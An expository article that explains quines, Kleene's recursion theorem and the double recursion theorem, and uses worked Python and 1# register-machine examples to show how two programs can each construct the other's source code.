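# How two programs can each contain the other's source code: quines, Kleene's recursion theorem and the limits that remain

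## Why does it seem that two programs cannot each know the other's source code?

A computer program is a text, and other programs can work on it. A compiler, for instance, translates a program from one language into another. A less familiar result from the theory of computation is that a program can also work on its own text without being given a copy, and that two different programs can each do this with the other's text. The American logician Stephen Kleene published the theorem behind this result in 1938. Programmers call the simplest case a quine, a program that takes no input and outputs its own source code. Game theorists and computer scientists later used the idea to study games in which the players are programs that read one another's code.

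Many people at first think that two programs cannot each contain the other's source code. Program A would have to contain the complete text of program B, plus code that does something with it, such as counting its lines or deciding whether to trade with B. B would have to contain the complete text of A, plus code that does something else with that text. Each program therefore seems to have to be longer than the other, which is impossible.

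This understandable reaction mixes three arguments, about nesting, length and information. The argument about length is valid, but it proves only a limited claim.

### Programs, interpreters and shortest descriptions

The source code of a program is the finite string of symbols that an interpreter runs. The interpreter is a machine or another program that carries out the instructions in that string. Anything else it receives is the input, and the string it produces is the output. Milovanov (2026), in *Limit on the computational power of C-random strings*, writes this as a function of two strings, D(p, y) = x, where D is the interpreter, p the program, y the input and x the output. For some p and y, the program never finishes, so there is no x.

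The length of a text is a poor guide to how much information it contains. A string of a million zeros is as long as a record of a million coin flips, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, but it can be produced by a much shorter program. In Python, the eighteen characters `print('0'*1000000)` are enough. A program that prints the coin flips usually has to contain the whole record. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. *Large Limits to Software Estimation* (2001) draws the same contrast with a row of ones, a row of repeated 123s and a row of digits with no obvious pattern. A program of a few bytes can print the ones, and the 123s take slightly more.

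Counting programs makes that "usually" exact. At most 2^(k+1) strings can have complexity k or less, as Milovanov notes, because there are no more than that many programs of k bits or fewer. A million flips have 2^1,000,000 possible records, so at most about one record in 524,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than the record. No string has a complexity much greater than its own length, because a program can always quote the string and print it.

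The shortest program depends, of course, on the language. Somebody could design a language with a one-letter command for a million zeros. But the dependence has a limit. To run programs from one language on the interpreter of another, it is enough to put a translator in front of them, and the translator has the same length whatever the program. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the resulting theorem: for any two universal machines U₁ and U₂ (machines that can imitate every other machine of their kind) there is a constant c such that the complexity of x on U₁ and the complexity of x on U₂ differ by at most c, for every x. It follows that small differences in complexity mean little. If A is three bits more complex than B in one language, B may be the more complex in another. Differences that can grow without limit are another matter, since no constant absorbs them. (Specialists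 distinguish "plain" complexity, which Milovanov's count concerns, from a "prefix" variant in which no valid program may be the beginning of another. The two differ by a logarithmic term at most.)

### The regress

Suppose that A's text contains all of B's text, and B's text contains all of A's. Write a[…] for A's own code wrapped around whatever it holds, and b[…] likewise for B. Then A = a[B] and B = b[A], so A = a[b[A]] = a[b[a[b[A]]]], and the nesting never ends. No finite string has that shape. Even A = a[b[A]] is impossible, because the copy of A inside B is only a part of A and therefore shorter than A, and an exact copy of A cannot be shorter than A.

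In March 1989, a contest on Usenet, a discussion network that predates the web, invited C programs whose output had to be their own source code. Brian Gilstrap of Southwestern Bell Telephone wrote that this seemed impossible to him because such a program is self-referential and "will end up with an infinite recursion". *Portable Self-Replicating C Contest* (Hearn, 1989) quotes his message at length. Gilstrap added that the question had bothered him for quite a while, and he asked to be corrected if the answer was trivial. His puzzle concerns one program and its own text, but the same loop arises with two programs and takes one more step to return to the start.

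Engineers met the same worry about machines that copy themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) is the proceedings of a NASA summer study that took self-replicating factories on the Moon seriously. Its section *Theoretical Background* lists objections the team had heard. One objection was that a machine that copies itself needs a description of itself, and because the description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on. Another was that if the machine inspects itself instead of using a description, the organ that does the inspecting cannot inspect itself. The team replied that several organs could share the job. A third was the maxim that a part can never comprehend the whole, which the team reported as something people took to be well known. The team concluded that self-replication involves no insoluble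 paradox.

The regress depends on the assumption that a program can hold a text only if that text is already written out inside the program's own. The Python line above is a counterexample. Its eighteen characters don't include a million zeros in a row, but running it produces them. A program can build a text instead of storing it, and a quine builds its own. The regress alone doesn't rule out two programs with different jobs doing this for each other, but whether they can is a separate question.

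### The length argument

Counting symbols shows that two programs, A and B, cannot each contain the other and at least one more symbol. Let |A| and |B| be the number of symbols in each. If A contains B and at least one more symbol, then |A| ≥ |B| + 1. If B contains A and at least one more symbol, then |B| ≥ |A| + 1. Together, these give |A| ≥ |A| + 2, which is impossible.

The argument works even without the extra symbol. If two finite strings A and B each contain the other verbatim, neither can be longer than the other, so they have the same length. A string that contains another string of its own length is identical to it, so A and B are the same string. Two different programs therefore cannot each contain the other's source code as an unbroken run of symbols, even if they use self-reference.

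But the proof assumes that each program contains a verbatim copy of the other. The line of Python produces a text more than fifty thousand times its own length, so a program can encode a text longer than itself. A defender of the argument could fairly reply that zeros are a special case, that real programs are much less repetitive, and that a program already reduced to its minimum length has, by definition, no shorter description. This reply shifts the argument from the length of the texts to the information in them.

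This argument is easy to confuse with another one about size. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the problems facing an agent who reasons about a world she is part of, describes a character named Emmy who lives inside her environment. Because she is smaller than it, she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of all of it in her head. That seems right, but Emmy is part of the world she models, whereas neither A nor B is part of the other. *Embedded Agency* also gives a toy problem in which the source code for an agent and the source code for a universe can refer to each other by quining.

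### The complexity argument

Now measure in bits of Kolmogorov complexity instead of symbols. Compression no longer helps, since K already counts the shortest form of everything. A has to hold B. A also has a rule of its own, r, for what to do with B's text, and r may be as elaborate as one likes. So it seems that A must be at least as complex as B and r together:

K(A) ≥ K(B) + K(r).

B holds A and has its own rule, s:

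K(B) ≥ K(A) + K(s).

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling gives 0 ≥ K(r) + K(s). The choice of language introduces constants that make each inequality slightly imprecise, but they don't remove the contradiction, because the constants are fixed while the rules can be arbitrarily long. Each program would still have to be much more complex than the other.

The version of this argument that most deserves respect comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, whose work in the late 1940s moved machine self-replication from philosophy into science and engineering, according to Sipper's *Go Forth*. In lectures he gave in Illinois in December 1949, which appear in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, von Neumann said that an automaton A that can make an automaton B "must contain a complete description of B and also rules" for building it. This gives a strong impression that complication is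 "degenerative", in his word, because the maker must be more complicated than what it makes. Machine tools, for example, are more complicated than the parts they produce. *Theoretical Background* records a folk version in which an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars will ever make an assembly line.

Von Neumann did not accept the conclusion, because living things copy themselves and, over evolutionary time, simple organisms have given rise to far more complicated ones. He remarked that within a minute a person can come to find either degeneration or its opposite obvious. He thought that complication does degenerate below some minimum size, which he guessed to be in the millions of elementary parts, and that above this size an automaton can build others as complex as itself or more so. The guess is hard to test because, as he admitted, he did not know what complication was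 or how to measure it, and he fell back on the number of parts as a crude standard. Kolmogorov complexity, which dates from the 1960s, is a precise measure that makes the two inequalities above checkable.

They assume that the information in the two programs adds up, so that A needs one set of bits for B's text and a separate set for its own rule. This is about right for unrelated texts. For example, two independent records of a million coin flips take about two million bits. But it can be badly wrong for related texts. The right measure is the complexity of the pair, K(x, y), which Milovanov defines as the complexity of one string that encodes both x and y. If x and y are the same record of a million coin flips, the pair takes only about one million bits. A and B are related too, because B is supposed to contain A's text, including the rule r.

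### Possession and prediction

The word "know" can mean more than one thing here, and much of the impossibility claim's appeal comes from confusing the meanings. A program possesses a text if it can produce that text exactly, from its own code or from its input. A program predicts another program if it correctly computes the other's output without seeing it. A program can do either without the other. For example, a program can possess the text of a chess engine and only count its lines, and a one-line rule can predict a thousand-page program that only ever prints a zero.

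Two programs can easily have each other's source code if they receive it as input. If a tournament organiser gives A the text of B and B the text of A, neither text has to contain any of the other. None of the three arguments applies here, because they concern programs that must get the other's text from their own code.

Several published statements of the regress are about prediction. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the difficulty of modelling an agent's intentions when that agent is modelling a second agent, which is in turn modelling the first. The paper treats the depth of this recursion as a limit on computation and suggests that mutual influence between agents makes goal-directedness intractable to model, which may well be true. If programs A and B each try to predict the other by running it, the regress does return as a computation that never stops,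 even though both source texts are finite.

Habryka's *Diagonalization*, a forum post about conflict with a more competent adversary, also describes this kind of case in terms of size. He calls one agent strictly more competent than another if it can predict, with little effort, everything the other will do, including its reactions to the prediction. He says the stronger agent in some sense contains the weaker. He uses rock, paper, scissors to argue that two agents cannot both predict each other this way. A predicts that B will play rock, so A plays paper. B, who also predicts perfectly, foresees this and plays scissors, so A's prediction was false. A reader objected that the problem arises only when one agent acts contrary to what the other would have predicted, and Habryka agreed and revised his description of the proof. With that restriction the argument works, but it doesn't rely on anything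 about the players' source code. Two players could each have the other's full source code and still be in the same position.

One theorem comes close to the naive claim. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) ranks idealised agents by assigning each an ordinal, a type of number that extends counting past the finite. Informally, it proves that if A knows B's code and also knows that B is truthful, then A is more intelligent than B, provided the agents have some rudimentary knowledge of ordinals. Two such agents cannot know both things about each other, because each one's ordinal would have to be larger than the other's. The complexity argument was meant to establish this asymmetry. However, the theorem requires A to know that what B knows is true, which is much more than having B's code, so it does not apply to two agents that merely have each other's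 source code.

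## How can a program contain its own source code?

The most obvious way to write a quine, putting the program's text inside a print statement, does not work. In Python, `print('hello')` outputs `hello`, which is not the program. `print("print('hello')")` outputs `print('hello')`, which is the previous program but not the new one. Adding more layers of quotation cannot help, because a program that prints a single quoted string is always longer than its output. It needs nine characters for the word `print`, the brackets and the quotation marks, plus at least one character for each character of output (not counting the line break that Python adds at the end).

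A program can print its own source code by reading it from a file, but programmers regard this as cheating because the file is a form of input, and a quine by definition takes no input.

### A quine in two lines

The University of Waterloo's *Recursion Theorem*, a set of lecture notes, has a Python program that succeeds:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line gives the name `s` to a string. Python reads the two characters `\n` inside the quotation marks as one character, a line break, so the string itself looks like this:

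```
s = %r
print(s %% s)
```

This is nearly the text of the program, except that `%r` stands where the quoted string should be and one percent sign is doubled.

The second line of the program fixes both differences. In Python, a percent sign between a string and a value produces a copy of the string with two changes. It replaces `%r` with the value, written as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and `\n` for a line break. It replaces `%%` with a single `%`. Here the string and the value are both `s`, so Python works through the string as follows.

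| Piece of `s` | What Python outputs | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| `s = ` | `s = ` | 4 |
| `%r` | `'s = %r\nprint(s %% s)'` | 23 |
| line break | line break | 1 |
| `print(s ` | `print(s ` | 8 |
| `%%` | `%` | 1 |
| ` s)` | ` s)` | 3 |

The 40 characters of output match the program exactly. The `%r` and `%%` inside the quoted copy stay unchanged because the operator does not process text it has inserted.

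The program works because it uses the same string twice. The `s` to the left of the percent sign is a template for the program, and the `s` to the right is data, which Python copies into the template in quotation marks. The failed attempts needed a new string to describe each old one. Here `s` describes all the code around it, and the program prints `s` itself by copying the string it already has.

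A small change can break a quine. If somebody adds a space at the end of the first line, the program still runs, but its output lacks the space and no longer matches the source. Adding a space to the string as well, after `%r`, fixes this.

### The same construction with two symbols

A program can reproduce itself without a convenient feature like Python's `%r`. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss builds a self-reproducing program in a language with almost no conveniences. He calls the language 1#, after the two symbols in its alphabet.

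A 1# program works on registers, R1, R2, R3 and so on, each of which holds a string of 1s and #s. Every instruction is a row of 1s followed by one to five #s. The instruction `1#` adds a 1 to the end of R1, and `1##` adds a #. `11#` and `11##` do the same to R2. Three #s make the program jump forward and four make it jump back, by as many instructions as there are 1s. Five #s remove the leftmost symbol of a register and send the program to one of three places, depending on whether the symbol was a 1, the symbol was a #, or the register was empty. The output is whatever R1 holds when the program stops.

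Programs and data therefore use the same two symbols. Register machines that work on strings go back to a 1963 paper by John Shepherdson and Howard Sturgis, as Moss notes, but there every symbol has its own print instruction. If such an instruction counts as a single symbol, it needs a print instruction of its own, and no finite alphabet is big enough. 1# avoids this problem because each instruction is a word in the same alphabet that the instructions write.

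The construction needs two programs, which Moss calls write and diag.

Given a string x, `write` produces a program that prints x. It replaces each 1 in x with `1#` and each # with `1##`. For example, `write(1#)` is `1#1##`, which adds a 1 and then a # to R1.

Given x, diag produces write(x) followed by x, so diag(`1#`) is `1#1##1#`. If this program starts with empty registers, its first five symbols put `1#` into R1. Its last two symbols are the instruction `1#`, which adds another 1, so the output is `1#1`. For every program x, diag(x) first writes the text of x into R1 and then runs x on it. Its output is therefore the output of x when x receives its own text as input.

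The program diag does nothing more complicated than copying. A loop takes the symbols of x out of R1 one at a time, puts each into R2, and adds the matching piece of write(x) to R3. When R1 is empty, the program moves R3 into R1 and then adds R2 at the end.

Applying diag to its own text gives write(diag) followed by diag, a program Moss calls self. If self starts with empty registers, the write(diag) part puts the text of diag into R1. The diag part then replaces that text with write(diag) followed by diag, which is the text of self. Based on Moss's list of instructions, diag is 176 symbols long and self is 602.

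Moss also translates diag into English as "write the instructions to write what you see before it". Applied to the phrase "write me", this gives a list of commands (print "w", print "r" and so on) followed by "write me". Applied to itself, it gives a long list of commands that print the sentence letter by letter, followed by the sentence itself. Anyone who carries out the list and then the sentence ends up with the same list and sentence.

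### Building a value into a program

Kleene's recursion theorem also covers programs that do more with their own source code than print it, and its proof needs one more tool, the s-m-n theorem.

Write run(p, x) for the output when the interpreter runs program p on input x, and run(p, y, x) for the output when p takes two inputs, y and x. The s-m-n theorem concerns a fixed procedure S, the specialiser, which takes a program p and a value y and returns a new program with that value built in:

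run(S(p, y), x) = run(p, y, x), for every p, y and x.

The equals sign means that either both sides finish with the same output or neither finishes. If p adds two numbers, S(p, 3) is a program that adds 3 to its input. In the theorem's name, m is the number of inputs that S fixes and n is the number it leaves open, and here both are one.

The specialiser edits p's text without running p, so it always finishes, even if p would run forever. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (Jones, 2013) shows how small the edit can be. In a simple language, a program that begins by reading two inputs, q and d, becomes one that reads only d and then sets q to the given value. The rest of the text stays the same. In 1#, the new program moves its input from R1 to R2, writes y into R1 using the instructions from write(y), and then runs p.

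### Kleene's recursion theorem

Suppose a programmer wants a program that uses its own source code for some purpose. She can describe the job with a blank where the source code should go. Call this description a template, and write it as a function f(e, x), where e is the blank and x is the ordinary input. The template "output the length of your own text" is then f(e, x) = the length of e. Kleene's theorem is that every such blank can be filled:

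For every computable f(e, x) there is a program e such that run(e, x) = f(e, x) for every x.

At first sight, finding e requires having e already. The proof gets around this by starting with a different program.

Let v be a program with two inputs, y and x. It first computes S(y, y), which is the program y with its own text built in as its first input, and then outputs f(S(y, y), x). Such a program exists because S and f are computable and v only computes one after the other. The program we want is e = S(v, v), as the following steps show.

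| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| run(e, x) = run(S(v, v), x) | e is S(v, v) |
| = run(v, v, x) | the s-m-n theorem, with v as the program and also as the value |
| = f(S(v, v), x) | v computes f(S(y, y), x), and here y is v |
| = f(e, x) | S(v, v) is e |

The self-reference appears in the last step. When e runs, it computes S(v, v) and passes the result to f as text. We also made e by computing S(v, v), and the specialiser gives the same result each time, so the text that e computes while running is exactly the text of e.

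This construction is not circular, because the text of v mentions f and S but not e. A programmer can therefore finish v before e exists, then make e with one application of S. The finished program contains v twice, once as code to run and once as a quoted value, and builds its whole text from these. It does not contain that text as an unbroken run of symbols, which the length argument rules out. The string `s` in the Python quine has the same role as the quoted v.

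Readers who find the proof suspiciously quick are in good company. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, says that it "has always seemed too short and tricky" and that people have put considerable effort into explaining how anybody would discover it. When some of Kleene's students asked him, he replied, perhaps jokingly, that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. ("Second" distinguishes the result from another recursion theorem in Kleene's 1952 textbook.)

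Moss proves the theorem for 1# slightly differently, without using S, and the resulting programs are easy to read. Each program sets its input aside in R4, rebuilds its own text in R1, moves the input to R2, and does the job the template describes. The University of Waterloo notes describe a similar construction for a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and summarize the theorem as "Every Turing machine can obtain its own description."

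Rebuilding the text takes time. Jones implemented 1# and counted steps. For a small job, the program spent between 20,000 and 40,000 steps on preparation before it read its input, and a version that followed Kleene's proof took about twice as long as Moss's. Much of this time comes from handling strings one symbol at a time. Jones also describes TINY, a language with no loops or tests, so every program in it finishes after a fixed number of steps. TINY can still carry out Kleene's construction, although it is far too weak to compute most things.

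### What a program can do with its own text

The quine is the special case f(e, x) = e, in which the program outputs its text and ignores its input. The theorem also allows any other computable use of the text, such as measuring it, comparing it with something, running it, or passing it to another program.

Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, gives an example of a program that measures its own length. Call a program minimal if no shorter program does the same job. Suppose that some procedure could list infinitely many minimal programs. Then we could write a program R that measures its own length, goes through the list until it finds a program M longer than R, and then does whatever M does. The search must succeed because only finitely many programs are as short as R or shorter. But R does the same job as M and is shorter, so M is not minimal. This contradiction shows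 that no such procedure can exist. Nor can an optimiser that reduces every program to its minimum length, since running it on one program after another would produce the list.

A program that compares is worth working through in full. We want a program that answers 1 if its input is its own text and 0 if the input is anything else. Writing the text into the program as a quoted string, ready for comparison, fails for the same reason as the attempts with `print`. With the theorem, the template is enough:

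f(e, x) = 1 if x = e, and 0 otherwise.

Comparing two strings is computable, so the theorem applies. As in the proof, v takes y and x, computes S(y, y), and checks whether the result equals x. The program e = S(v, v) therefore computes S(v, v), which is its own text, and compares it with the input. It always finishes because the specialiser and the comparison always finish.

In Python, the quine needs only a small change:

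```
s = 's = %r\nprint(int(open(0).read() == s %% s))\n'
print(int(open(0).read() == s % s))
```

`open(0).read()` reads the whole input, and `s % s` builds the text of the program, as before. `==` compares the two, and `int` turns the result into 1 or 0. The string now ends with `\n` because the text must match the file exactly, including the final line break.

Moss sets nearly the same task as an exercise and says, in quotation marks, that such a program "knows itself". It does so only in the sense that it has its own text, and it doesn't identify other programs that behave the same way. If a space is added at the end of the first line of the Python version, the altered program outputs 0 when given its own text and 1 when given the original's. Fenner goes further and says that the recursion theorem refutes a naive argument against artificial intelligence, that humans are self-aware and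 machines are not. That conclusion seems hasty. The theorem shows that a program can use its own description, which removes one bad reason for thinking machines could not be self-aware, but comparing two strings is far from what people usually mean by self-awareness.

A program can run its own text instead of using recursion, the programming technique in which a procedure calls itself. For example, the factorial of n is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to n, and a template for computing it is f(e, n) = 1 if n = 0, and n × run(e, n − 1) otherwise. The theorem turns this template into a program that computes factorials, even in a language whose procedures cannot call themselves. Turing machines, for instance, have no built-in recursion but can compute factorials this way.

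The result is correct but extremely slow. In experiments in 1989, Jones and three colleagues found that the time grew exponentially with n, rather than in proportion to n as one might expect. The program contains an interpreter, which it uses to run its own text. That text includes the interpreter, so the interpreter ends up interpreting itself, n levels deep. Jones reports that the team solved this by adding a symbol to the language that stands for the text of the program currently running, which the interpreter already has. This made the time proportional to n, but every program had to run through the interpreter, and Jones concedes that the extension is "somewhat inelegant (even hacky)".

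A program that contains its own source code may still never finish. With the template f(e, x) = run(e, x), the theorem requires only that run(e, x) = run(e, x), which is true of every program e. The program that the proof constructs builds its own source code and runs it, and the copy does the same, without end.

A program can also pass its text to another program. The template f(e, q) = run(q, e) gives a program e that takes another program q as input and runs q on e's text, so the input is run as a program and e's text becomes the data. Jones calls this application "mind-boggling", but it needs no special treatment in the proof.

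Textbooks often give a version by the logician Hartley Rogers, in which, for any computable function h that turns programs into programs, there is a program e whose behaviour h leaves unchanged, so e and h(e) behave identically. Kleene's version instead lets a program use its own text. Fenner derives each version from the other.

### From Kleene to Hofstadter

Kleene (1981) writes in *Origins of Recursive Function Theory* that he found the recursion theorem before July 1935, while working in the lambda-calculus, a notation for functions invented by his teacher Alonzo Church. He called it "circular definition". He needed it again for a 1938 paper on notations for ordinal numbers, and found a proof in the new setting that was "less than one line long". According to Moschovakis, the statement and the complete proof are in the last two lines of a section of that paper. Jones finds it surprising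 that a proof written years before the first electronic computers should in essence build a self-reproducing program.

Von Neumann found the same structure while designing self-reproducing machines. His automaton has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a description specifies, and a copier, which duplicates the description. A controller runs them in turn and puts the copy into the new machine. The description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller. It does not have to cover itself, because the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, and this avoids a regress of descriptions of descriptions. The Python quine works the same way, with `s` as the description. In 1951, Kleene used the recursion theorem to study von Neumann's automata.

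Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "quine" in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), in honour of the American philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, who had studied sentences that refer to themselves indirectly. Quine's best-known example is a paradox: "Yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation" yields falsehood when preceded by its quotation. The sentence refers to itself without the words "this sentence" by using one phrase twice, first in quotation marks and then without them.

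## How can two different programs each contain the other's source code?

A quine becomes a pair of programs that print each other if it has a number in it that tells the two apart. Here is program A, in Python:

```
n=0; s='n=%d; s=%r; print(s%%(1-n,s))'; print(s%(1-n,s))
```

Program B begins with `n=1` and is otherwise the same:

```
n=1; s='n=%d; s=%r; print(s%%(1-n,s))'; print(s%(1-n,s))
```

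The semicolons separate three instructions. The first sets the number `n`, the second sets the string `s`, and the third fills in the string's blanks and prints the result. This time the string has two blanks. `%d` takes the whole number `1-n`, and `%r` takes `s` in quotation marks, as before. In A, `n` is 0, so `1-n` is 1, and Python works through the string as follows.

| Piece of `s` | What A outputs | Characters |
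|---|---|---|
| `n=` | `n=` | 2 |
| `%d` | `1` | 1 |
| `; s=` | `; s=` | 4 |
| `%r` | `'n=%d; s=%r; print(s%%(1-n,s))'` | 31 |
| `; print(s` | `; print(s` | 9 |
| `%%` | `%` | 1 |
| `(1-n,s))` | `(1-n,s))` | 8 |

These 56 characters are the text of B. When B runs, only the second row changes. In that row, `n` is 1, so `1-n` is 0, and B outputs the text of A. Two different programs that output each other's source code form a mutual quine.

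A and B have the same length and differ only in their third character, so neither can contain the other as an unbroken run of symbols. Each contains the string `s`, which is a recipe for both texts, and a marker, `n`, that records which of the two programs it is. The regress came from writing A = a[B] and B = b[A], with each finished text inside the other. Here A is the recipe with a 0 and B is the recipe with a 1. The recipe contains neither finished text, so the nesting never starts. (If `1-n` is changed to `n` in both places, each program prints itself instead.)

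In *Self generating programs*, Stajano (1998) describes writing such a pair in Python as a warm-up for a conference talk. He wanted to persuade users of Python and Tcl, another language, to learn from each other, and he ended the talk with a Python program and a Tcl program that generated each other. Most of the work went into reconciling the two languages' rules for quotation marks. He assumed others had already had the idea, though he knew of no example.

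Moss sets a mutual quine as an exercise for his two-symbol language 1#, and requires the "twin" programs to be different. Without that condition, any quine would be its own twin. Kleene's theorem gives a quick solution. Take the template "output write(e)", where e is the program's own text and write(e) is the program that prints e. The theorem supplies a program e that outputs write(e), and write(e) outputs e. They are different because write(e) is at least twice as long as e. In Python, the same idea gives a program of 61 characters:

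```
s='s=%r;print("print(%%r)"%%(s%%s))';print("print(%r)"%(s%s))
```

The first program is 61 characters long and outputs a single `print` instruction with those 61 characters in quotation marks. That instruction is the second program. It is 72 characters long, and running it prints the first program. Only the second program stores the other's source code directly, since the first builds its output as it runs.

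### The double recursion theorem

A and B are arguably too similar to count as two different programs, since they differ in one digit and do the same job. The original puzzle was about programs that do different jobs, each as complex as one likes, and the double recursion theorem covers that case. Fenner traces the theorem to Smullyan's *Theory of Formal Systems* (1961), and Moss adds that Smullyan used it in work related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

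The theorem starts from two templates, p(a, b, x) and q(a, b, x). Each has one blank for the first program's source code, one for the second's, and an ordinary input x. The theorem says that both templates can have their blanks filled at once:

For all computable p(a, b, x) and q(a, b, x) there are programs a\* and b\* such that, for every x,

run(a\*, x) = p(a\*, b\*, x) and run(b\*, x) = q(a\*, b\*, x).

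The theorem follows from Kleene's recursion theorem. The proof starts with one program, e, that can do both jobs and takes a marker, i, that selects which one it does. The specialiser S, which builds a value into a program, then makes two programs out of e. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (Imamura, 2026) gives essentially this proof.

First, define a template g(e, i, x) with one blank, e, and two ordinary inputs, i and x. It computes a = S(e, 0) and b = S(e, 1), then computes p(a, b, x) if i is 0 or q(a, b, x) if i is 1. For any other i it can run forever.

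Second, we apply Kleene's theorem to g, which is computable because S, p and q are. The theorem works with two ordinary inputs just as it does with one, so there is a program e such that run(e, i, x) = g(e, i, x) for every i and x.

Third, let a\* = S(e, 0) and b\* = S(e, 1). The first equation then holds for these reasons:

| Step | Reason |
|---|---|
| run(a\*, x) = run(S(e, 0), x) | a\* is S(e, 0) |
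| = run(e, 0, x) | the specialiser built in the value 0 |
| = g(e, 0, x) | Kleene's theorem |
| = p(S(e, 0), S(e, 1), x) | the definition of g when i is 0 |
| = p(a\*, b\*, x) | the definitions of a\* and b\* |

The second equation needs the same steps with the marker 1:

run(b\*, x) = run(e, 1, x) = g(e, 1, x) = q(S(e, 0), S(e, 1), x) = q(a\*, b\*, x).

Only e refers to its own text in the ordinary way. When a\* runs, e rebuilds its own text, then applies the specialiser to it twice, once with each marker, to produce the texts of a\* and b\*. The Python pair does the same when it fills in its recipe with a 0 or a 1.

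Every step of the construction is a finite operation on text, so a computer can carry it out. Given the texts of p and q, a fixed procedure produces a\* and b\* without searching for a pair that fits.

Moss states the theorem for 1# but says he lacks the space to exhibit the two programs. But his specialiser shows how they would differ. It uses the instructions from `write` to build in a value, so if the symbols 1 and # serve as the markers, a\* contains `1#` where b\* contains `1##`, and the rest is identical. This makes b\* one symbol longer than a\*, whatever the two jobs are.

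### A pair with different jobs

In the next example, one program reports the length of its partner and the other counts how often the letter c occurs in its partner. This is the first program:

```
n = 0
j = ['print(len(t))', 'print(t.count("c"))']
s = 'n = %d\nj = %r\ns = %r\nt = s %% (1-n, j, s, j[1-n])\n%s'
t = s % (1-n, j, s, j[1-n])
print(len(t))
```

And this is the second:

```
n = 1
j = ['print(len(t))', 'print(t.count("c"))']
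s = 'n = %d\nj = %r\ns = %r\nt = s %% (1-n, j, s, j[1-n])\n%s'
t = s % (1-n, j, s, j[1-n])
print(t.count("c"))
```

The list `j` holds both jobs as quoted text. Python counts from zero, so `j[0]` is the first job and `j[1]` the second. The string `s` is again the recipe. It now has four blanks, for the marker, the list of jobs, the recipe itself and the one job that the program will do. The last blank is `%s`, which inserts text without quotation marks, so Python will run it as an instruction.

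The fourth line fills in the recipe for the partner and stores the result in `t`. In the first program, `1-n` is 1, so `t` is the complete text of the second program, beginning with `n = 1` and ending with `print(t.count("c"))`. In the second program, `1-n` is 0, so `t` is the complete text of the first.

Each program's output describes its partner's source code. The first program prints 161, the length of the second, while its own length is 155 characters (counting line breaks, but with none at the end). The second prints 2, because the letter c occurs twice in the first program, both times inside the list. If it had counted the letter in its own text, it would have printed 4.

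Other jobs need only a different list and different last lines. In an exercise Fenner sets, the first program outputs the second's text, and the second tests whether its input is exactly the first's text, without opening the first program's file. The templates are p(a, b, x) = b for the first program, and q(a, b, x) = 1 if x = a and 0 otherwise for the second. In Python, the first program's job becomes `print(t, end="")` and the second's becomes `print(int(open(0).read() == t))`.

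In the theorem's proof, e contains both jobs as runnable code, and the marker selects between them. In the Python version, each program contains only its own job as runnable code and stores its partner's as quoted text. Fenner's proof of the theorem also works this way and uses no marker.

He uses two programs, E and F, each of which takes two texts, M and N, and outputs a new program. E's output runs M on the pair (M, N) to get r, runs N on the same pair to get s, and then computes p(r, s, x). F's output is the same except that it computes q(r, s, x) instead of p(r, s, x). Given the pair (E, F), E outputs a program a\* and F outputs a program b\*. When a\* runs, it runs E on (E, F) to get a\*, runs F on (E, F) to get b\*, and then computes p(a\*, b\*, x). Likewise, b\* computes q(a\*, b\*, x).

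Moss suggests a more intricate use, a pair in which each program's output depends on which of the two texts it receives as input:

| Input | Output of a\* | Output of b\* |
|---|---|---|
| the text of a\* | the text of b\* | the text of b\* |
| the text of b\* | the text of a\* | the text of a\* followed by the text of b\* |

The templates can compare x with a and with b, and output the text in the matching row. This works only if a\* and b\* are different texts, since otherwise both rows would apply to the same input. The theorem as stated doesn't guarantee this, but the construction makes them different as long as the specialiser writes 0 and 1 differently.

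Rogers's theorem on transformations of a single program also has a version for two programs. Suppose f and g are computable functions that take two program texts and return one. Then there are programs a\* and b\* such that a\* behaves like f(a\*, b\*) and b\* behaves like g(a\*, b\*). Fenner leaves the proof as an exercise, but it follows directly from applying the double recursion theorem to the templates p(a, b, x) = run(f(a, b), x) and q(a, b, x) = run(g(a, b), x).

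### Three programs or more

Nothing in the derivation depends on there being only two programs. With k templates, f₁ to f_k, each with k blanks, let the marker run from 1 to k. The program e computes S(e, 1), S(e, 2) and so on up to S(e, k), and then does the job that its marker selects. If eᵢ = S(e, i), then

run(eᵢ, x) = fᵢ(e₁, …, e_k, x) for every i from 1 to k and every x.

Imamura states the theorem in this form and points out that anyone who has the source code of one program built this way can reconstruct the whole family.

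In Python, three programs that print one another in a ring need only a different rule for the marker:

```
n=0; s='n=%d; s=%r; print(s%%((n+1)%%3,s))'; print(s%((n+1)%3,s))
```

A percent sign between two numbers gives the remainder after division, so the marker goes from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and from 2 back to 0. Replacing both 3s with another number k gives a ring of k programs.

The ring can even be left open. Another of Moss's exercises asks for an infinite sequence of different programs, each of which outputs the next. If the marker simply increases by one, the Python version is:

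```
n=0; s='n=%d; s=%r; print(s%%(n+1,s))'; print(s%(n+1,s))
```

This program prints the one that begins with `n=1`, which prints the one that begins with `n=2`, and so on without end. The programs are all different but contain the same string `s`.

### Why the programs have to be built together

The double recursion theorem produces two programs from two templates, rather than adding two finished programs to each other. Building the pair requires both templates, because the recipe that the programs share includes both.

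Suppose instead that B is already finished and doesn't refer to A. A programmer can still write an A that holds B by pasting B's text into A as a quoted string, which doesn't require the recursion theorem. But B does not hold A. Writing A doesn't change which texts B can produce from its own code, and a program that counts lines or plays chess is very unlikely to produce A. For B to hold A, somebody has to change B, and then A's copy of B is out of date.

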